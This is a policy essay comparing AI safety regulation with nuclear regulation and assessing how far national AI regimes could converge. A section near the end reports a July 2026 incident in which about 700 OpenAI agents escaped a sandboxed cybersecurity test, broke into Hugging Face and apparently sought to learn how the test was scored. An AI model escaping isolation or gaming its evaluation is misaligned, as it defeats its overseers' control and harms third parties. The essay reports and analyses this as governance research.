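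The order of events also matters. A federal regulator already existed when Congress kept the states out of regulating radiation safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed the federal government's authority over safety but let California refuse new reactors on economic grounds. A federal law that suspended state AI rules before the federal government had a working system of its own would leave a regulatory gap that American nuclear law avoided.

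AI rules change often, as they have in Washington, New York and Brussels, but late changes do less damage than they did in nuclear construction. A developer can add a filter in days and retrain part of a model in weeks, so a new requirement rarely ruins years of work. But a company that prepares early may spend money on duties that a government then delays, which gives it less reason to prepare early next time.

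Rules that never changed would cause problems too, because a test that is demanding today may be trivial next year. The EU's code therefore asks for state-of-the-art evaluations, which leaves companies with the same kind of uncertainty that Germany's open-ended nuclear licensing law created.

### Features with no nuclear equivalent

A country could acquire an AI model by copying its files over the internet, but it could not acquire a working reactor this way. The files store the model's parameters, or weights. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over an hour. Copying the files doesn't require the expensive chips needed to run the model.

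Klyman and Piliero point out that many models only one generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove their safeguards by training them on a small amount of harmful data. A nuclear regulator can order an operator to shut a faulty reactor, but neither the developer nor the AI Office can withdraw copies of a model that are already on thousands of private computers. Nearly all the safety work on these models therefore has to happen before release.

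People can also use a model in one country while it runs in another. A German regulator could inspect any reactor in Germany, but a German user's request may go to a data centre in the United States. The EU and South Korea deal with this by regulating companies that serve their markets, which works only if the company has something to lose there. Nuclear accidents cross borders too, but neighbouring governments know where the reactors are.

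The timescales are also very different. Reactors take years to build and can run for sixty years, while leading AI developers release new models every few months. The 18-month limit that Trump set for reviewing a new reactor would be fast for nuclear power, but several generations of AI models would be released in that time. An AI regulator that waits for years of operating experience, as nuclear regulators do, will be studying models that few people still use.

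Finally, there is no agreed measure of AI risk. Nuclear regulators can compare a plant's estimated chance of core damage with a numerical target. These estimates have been wrong, but engineers agree on what they are estimating. AI developers test whether a model can help with a dangerous task. To turn the result into a probability of harm, they would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, what else those people can do, and how well the safeguards will work. Wasil and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, want developers to demonstrate that they keep certain risks below set thresholds, as nuclear operators must. Whether they have done so will remain partly a matter of judgement until there is a better way to measure the risks.

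### Is the nuclear comparison worth making?

Several critics think nuclear comparisons mislead AI policymakers. AI Frontiers gives three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. Second, suppliers can restrict access to enriched uranium, but chips are harder to control, as large-scale smuggling to China shows, and algorithms and trained models spread easily. Third, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. AI Frontiers recommends learning instead from bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

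Klyman and Piliero agree that chips are a physical input that governments can partly control, but think the differences outweigh the similarities. A power station can run without making bomb material, so inspectors can distinguish peaceful from military work. A model that helps chemists design drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent, and it has no separate harmful mode to forbid. They recommend norms for how countries and companies behave, and risk assessments before release. Gibbons adds that releasing a powerful, improvable tool to the public has no parallel in nuclear weapons.

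These critics are mostly thinking of weapons, and some of their objections are weaker when AI is compared with power stations. The value of electricity, like that of AI, increases by degrees. A safety regulator needs to know who operates a dangerous technology, but doesn't have to keep it from everyone else. The objection that AI has many uses remains strong, because a reactor has one main purpose and regulators can list most of the ways it might fail. The objection that AI is easy to copy is just as serious, since a published model may have thousands of operators whom no regulator can identify.

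Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. The 43 works use nuclear history to supply concepts, to warn about what failed, and to make ambitious proposals seem thinkable. Learning why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI can also be useful. For example, critics of an "IAEA for AI" have shown that inspectors would struggle to monitor software, so other researchers have concentrated on tracking chips.

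This defence has two problems. First, Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case. Most of the remaining researchers had presumably already found the comparison worthwhile, so the uses they found for it are weak evidence that it is useful. Second, if similarities and differences both count as lessons, no result could show that the comparison was useless. A stricter test is whether we learn something about AI from nuclear history that we would otherwise have missed or underrated. The example of South Korea's science ministry passes, because the history of nuclear regulators shows how hard it is for one body to both promote and police an industry.

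Hatz also mentions that researchers who study the invention of the bomb have only one case. Civil nuclear power at least offers many national programmes that used similar technology. Comparing them also fits LaRoche and Panda's argument in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

### What carries over

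| Nuclear driver or feature | Verdict | AI evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings for opponents | Carries over | Two states passed frontier laws while Congress did not |
| Independence and expertise of regulators | Carries over | Korea's science ministry funds developers and enforces their duties; the AI Office has few evaluators |
| Central or divided authority | Carries over | Washington and the states dispute who may regulate AI |
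| Public trust on its own | Carries over, as a weak driver | Americans worry most but have no federal law on frontier models |
| State ownership | Carries over in changed form | Governments use contracts, chips, subsidies and lobbying |
| Reliance on imported fuel | Carries over in changed form | Dependence on foreign chips and models leads governments to protect national developers |
| A single design | Carries over in changed form | A few models spread worldwide without state planning, and so do their flaws |
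| Stability of rules | Carries over in changed form | Rules change often, but late changes cost developers less |
| Market liberalisation | Carries over in changed form | Competition puts pressure on developers to release models quickly |
| Growth in demand | Does not carry over | Demand is growing in all five countries, so it can't explain their different rules |
| Control over a local site | Does not carry over | People can use a model that runs in another country |
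| Power to shut down a faulty unit | Does not carry over to downloadable models | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Years of experience with one design | Does not carry over | Developers replace models within months |
| An agreed measure of accident risk | Does not carry over | Tests show what a model can do, not how likely harm is |

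## How far could national AI safety regimes converge?

National AI safety regimes already share broad principles, and they could probably adopt similar methods for reporting incidents and testing models. A few governments that trust each other might accept one another's tests. A single international licence is unlikely while the United States opposes global rules and neither it nor China would let the other inspect its developers. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave governments a reason to cooperate. Most of what followed was promises, and some of it had begun before the incident.

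| Degree | What exists for AI | What people have proposed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Summit declarations, UN scientific panel | UN framework by late 2027 | American opposition to global rules |
| Matching requirements | Similar duties in the EU and some US states; joint tests by government institutes | Common tests and incident categories | No agreed limits on risk |
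| Mutual recognition | None for frontier models | Accepting a foreign institute's evaluation | Nobody checks the evaluators |
| Single licence | None, though the EU has one regulator for 27 countries | An international agency that certifies national regimes | The leading AI countries would have to accept inspection |

### Principles that most governments can sign

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All five countries signed the summit's declaration, agreeing that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm and that the companies building them have a particular responsibility for safety.

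Later texts had a mixed reception. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries signed a call for open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China and France signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not address national security enough, while Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation would hold the industry back. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a summit declaration that was voluntary and very general.

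In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up something more permanent, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue open to every government. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence but don't recommend policies. Even so, the United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). That should help, although the regulators who reviewed the EPR also had the same evidence about its control systems and still accepted different remedies.

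The most detailed recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

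The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, quicker warnings about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies that others have already downloaded. They will support independent testing only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

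Of the five countries, only France signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, China and the United States stayed out, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Germany's absence matters less than it seems, because EU law already imposes firmer duties there than the Call does.

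### Testing models in the same way

Some requirements have converged without any international agreement. New York followed California's wording, and South Korea chose the same compute threshold as both. A developer that sells worldwide also has good reason to write one safety framework that satisfies its strictest regulator, much as reactor vendors carry one country's requirement into their next design.

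It is harder to get governments to measure the same thing. In November 2024 several of them set up a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. France, South Korea, the United States and the EU were founding members, and China was not. The group now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run three joint exercises whose results are public:

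- **General abilities.** In 2024 institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results noticeably.
- **Languages.** The next exercise put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, covering five kinds of harm. The strength of the safeguards varied by language. So did the reliability of using another AI model to mark the answers, compared with human reviewers.
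- **Agents.** In 2025 the institutes tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were still so new.

So far, then, the institutes have learned more about their tests than about the models. Chance alone can produce large disagreements. Suppose a model succeeds at 45% of all the tasks that testers might set, and two institutes each try it on their own random sample of 100. The standard error of the difference between their results is:

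√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

About one time in twenty, the two results will differ by more than 14 points even if neither institute makes a mistake. With 1,000 tasks each, the figure falls to about 4 points. Institutes that want comparable results therefore have to agree on the number of tasks, the tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, as well as the subject of the test.

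Technical standards could settle these details. Standards bodies from all five countries take part in the international committee on AI, which has produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company organises its risk management. A company can meet it without showing that any particular model is safe. Britain plans to advance work on international AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The signatories of the Paris Call also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to put test methods in a shared public collection.

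None of this settles how much risk is acceptable. Two regulators could run an identical test, find that a model helps a beginner through 30% of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and disagree about whether its developer may release it. Guterres's suggested starting point includes agreed safety measures, basic oversight requirements and a testing regime (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). Of these, governments have done the most work on testing, but to agree on safety measures they would have to decide how much risk to accept.

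### Accepting another country's evaluation

Mutual recognition is difficult partly because governments issue so few approvals that others could recognise. China's content checks are the only approval required before launch in the five countries, and the other four governments would have little use for them. Governments could recognise evaluations instead. Suppose the EU's AI Office agreed to accept tests of an American model by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The arrangement might work like this:

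1. The two bodies agree which risks the tests cover and what result is good enough. They might include cyberattacks and biological weapons but leave large-scale manipulation to the AI Office, since American rules don't cover it.
2. The developer gives the American centre access to the model, including a version without its usual safeguards, so that testers can see what a user who removed them could do.
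3. The centre runs the tests and records exactly which version it examined, with which tools and filters.
4. The AI Office confirms that the company is offering the same version in Europe, and accepts the results in place of its own tests.
5. The centre tests the model again after any significant change. Either side can suspend the arrangement if it discovers serious mistakes.

The fourth step is harder for AI than for most products. Companies adjust their models and the tools around them every few weeks, so the results could soon be out of date.

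Someone would also have to check the evaluator. The EU and the United States did this for drug factory inspections under an agreement that took effect in 2017. The American drug regulator assessed the inspectors of each EU country, finishing in 2019, and EU officials assessed the American inspectors. Each side now generally relies on the other's inspections. For AI, foreign experts could sit in on evaluations and repeat a sample of them. They could also hide a dangerous ability in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it.

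The American centre would currently be an awkward partner. Because its tests are voluntary, a company could refuse access and leave the Europeans with no results to accept. A European regulator might also question how rigorously the centre tests models, given its instructions to support innovation. The results of the most important tests are also the hardest to share, because a detailed report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one.

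The law already allows small steps toward convergence. The EU's AI Act lets testing bodies from outside the EU assess high-risk products if their country has an agreement with the EU, though it has no such provision for frontier models. California can let developers report safety incidents under a federal rule instead of its own if it judges the federal rule at least as strict. Signatories of the Paris Call promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Under this wording, a small country could recognize another's standard instead of writing its own. Small countries probably have the most to gain, since few could staff an institute that tests frontier models.

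### An international agency

Most proposals for an international AI agency would stop short of a single licence. The mildest follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on reactor safety. Seokki Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) proposes common safety norms modelled on the IAEA's, to reduce the differences between national rules. Governments would write these norms with companies and other groups, and revise them as the technology changed. Cha also hopes cooperation would keep a few countries or companies from monopolising AI.

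Cha's plan would produce matching requirements at most, because national regulators would still make the decisions. That makes it easier for governments to accept than most plans. But the IAEA's standards often take years to revise, which would be too slow for AI. An AI body could avoid this delay by setting out what a developer must demonstrate and leaving the tests to a technical group that can change them quickly.

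A government also needs a reason to join. *Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) looks at how the IAEA both promoted nuclear technology and controlled it. Countries that accepted controls could get help with medicine, research and power. An AI agency might offer computing power or access to models on similar terms. There is demand for this. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

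However, promoting a technology can undermine efforts to control it. Law and Ho cite a study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Help with AI has the same weakness, since the chips that run a hospital's model can also run a hacker's. An agency could reduce the danger by running the chips itself and offering remote access, which it could withdraw, but it would then be a large provider of AI while also judging other providers.

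Other proposals would certify whole countries. Belfield imagines an International AI Agency growing out of the network of safety institutes. It would begin with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, and eventually test data-centre inspections. Countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a related scheme in which members would also ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

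Aviation provides a working precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' safety oversight against international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add routes to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023, after Mexico changed its law and strengthened its regulator. The threat of losing new routes gives a government a strong incentive to improve its whole regime, without foreign officials having to approve each airline or aircraft.

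Belfield argues that chips would provide similar leverage, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making them. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. But this leverage is weakest against the countries that matter most. Nobody could credibly threaten to cut off the United States, whose companies design the chips, and China is building its own chip industry to avoid being cut off. Certification might work on countries that buy the chips they need for frontier AI, but the United States and China, which lead the field, would have to accept it voluntarily.

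Trager's import ban would be hard to enforce, because so many companies use AI somewhere in their work that customs officers could hardly tell which goods to stop. A broad ban would also hurt the countries imposing it. Restricting AI services themselves would be more practical.

China prefers to coordinate AI safety through the United Nations. Zeng and colleagues call for a UN-centred system and argue that governance has become fragmented as countries' priorities and abilities have diverged. They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD monitor behind these figures relies on news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater press interest in AI. The Chinese government has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A UN system would give developing countries a voice they lack in the existing group of safety institutes. But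 Zeng and colleagues also criticise export controls and "technological blockades", so American officials are likely to see the plan partly as an argument against US chip policy.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Inspecting AI would be harder in one way than inspecting chemical factories, because chemical inspectors can take a sample and analyse it, whereas a visitor to a data centre sees the same racks of machines whether they are training a dangerous model or serving a chatbot.

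### What happened after the July break-in

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. The nuclear industry's accidents support this up to a point. The events of July 2026 are a first test of this for AI, though a mild one, since nobody was hurt.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated while OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

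California's response was the most clearly connected to the attack. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Although a single state brought the lawsuit, it could affect developers elsewhere. If a court decides what counts as adequate isolation for a test, every company that does business in California will have to take that ruling into account.

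The Paris Call came a week before the suit. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, said they saw value in sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", a description that fits the July break-in well. But the text doesn't mention the break-in. It refers to earlier summits, the G7 and a Security Council meeting in September, so it belongs to diplomacy that was going on anyway.

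On 23 November, at the Barbados summit, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. UN officials had been working towards a larger role in AI for several years, so although the timing is again suggestive, the incident may not have prompted any of these texts. It may only have made governments more willing to listen.

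The White House moved away from convergence, or at least no closer to it. In September, President Trump gathered leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

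A worse AI accident would probably do more to bring national regimes together, but its effect on reporting is easier to predict than its effect on licensing. After nuclear accidents, governments quickly accepted a duty to notify each other, which cost little, but rejected a design requirement that might have been expensive. An AI accident could likewise lead quickly to a duty to warn other countries, while a proposal to make developers withdraw existing models would meet the same resistance as a proposal to rebuild old reactors.

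An accident can also push countries' policies apart, as Chernobyl did with France and West Germany. Western governments could tell their citizens that the Soviet reactor was a type they didn't use. That excuse would be weaker for AI, because a faulty model would probably be running in many countries at once. But if the model came from a rival country, some governments would be more likely to ban it than to agree on common rules with that country.

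### Rivals with a shared interest

In May 2026, before the July break-in, the United States and China agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing to hold an official dialogue on AI that would end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent described the aim as keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

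In September Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*). The two governments still use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The name itself is trivial, but definitions matter. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that, before the first talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to define only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

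Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release, though he added that their approaches "will not always converge" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The incident channel is still vague. Two days before that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The channel won't be much use if an alert arrives at night and nobody has the authority to act on it.

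Both countries would suffer if either one's model escaped control or helped terrorists. Each also gains by staying ahead of the other, so safety talks are vulnerable to suspicion about intentions, access and verification, and who benefits more (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). Semafor reports that some American critics think the talks could backfire, and the disagreement doesn't follow party lines.

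The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, shows how the rivalry hinders convergence. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) quotes an American official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The article also quotes people familiar with the Chinese developers, who call distillation one factor among several.

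Testing each other's models for safety is awkward because distilling a model and testing it thoroughly both involve sending it a very large number of questions and keeping the answers. A Chinese institute that asked to evaluate an American model in depth would be asking for much the same access that the US government accuses Chinese companies of abusing. The two countries could still swap test methods and each run them on its own models, but they would then have to trust each other's results.

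American chips raise similar suspicions in China. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai write that American conditions on chip sales, including a requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing, have increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Belfield's plan for enforcing an international agreement includes safety features built into chips. A chip that reports its location to an international agency might look to a Chinese buyer like such a backdoor. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen.

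Cooperation between them is therefore most likely where neither side has to reveal how its models work. Each could alert the other to a rogue agent, or make a promise about nuclear or military decisions, without revealing this, although the other side couldn't verify the promise. Joint testing would require them to reveal it. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety found a similar limit, since simple devices passed between rivals much more easily than complex systems did.

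### Reasons to keep some differences

Full convergence might not be desirable even if governments could achieve it, because differences between regimes let people compare them. For example, New York's deadline for reporting incidents will soon be much shorter than California's. After a few years, people may be able to compare the two states, which they couldn't do if both had copied a federal rule, and see whether the shorter deadline brings useful warnings or just hasty ones.

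Such comparisons work less well for the safety of the models themselves. A developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so a strict rule in Europe may also protect users in Texas, and the two places will look equally safe whichever rule was responsible. This was easier for nuclear researchers because each reactor stayed in one country. Governments would learn more by comparing how regulators handle incidents, audits and access for outside researchers.

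Differences between regimes also protect against shared mistakes. Suppose each of four regulators has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If they all rely on the same test, the chance is 20%. Real mistakes are never fully independent, since evaluators read the same research and often use the same tools, so the benefit would be smaller. The benefit also depends on the regulator that finds the flaw telling the others.

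Compute thresholds may already be a shared mistake of this kind. If training computation is a poor guide to danger, the EU, South Korea, California and New York could all overlook the same dangerous models. China has no threshold, but its content checks might miss them too.

Differences between national regimes also cause problems. Companies spend money on overlapping paperwork, and some may release a model first wherever the rules are weakest. Governments with small budgets can't run a separate regime. The case for diversity is strongest for tests, where a second method may catch what the first one missed. It is weakest for incident reports, because regulators gain nothing from describing the same event in incompatible ways, and a warning only helps another country if officials there can understand it in time.
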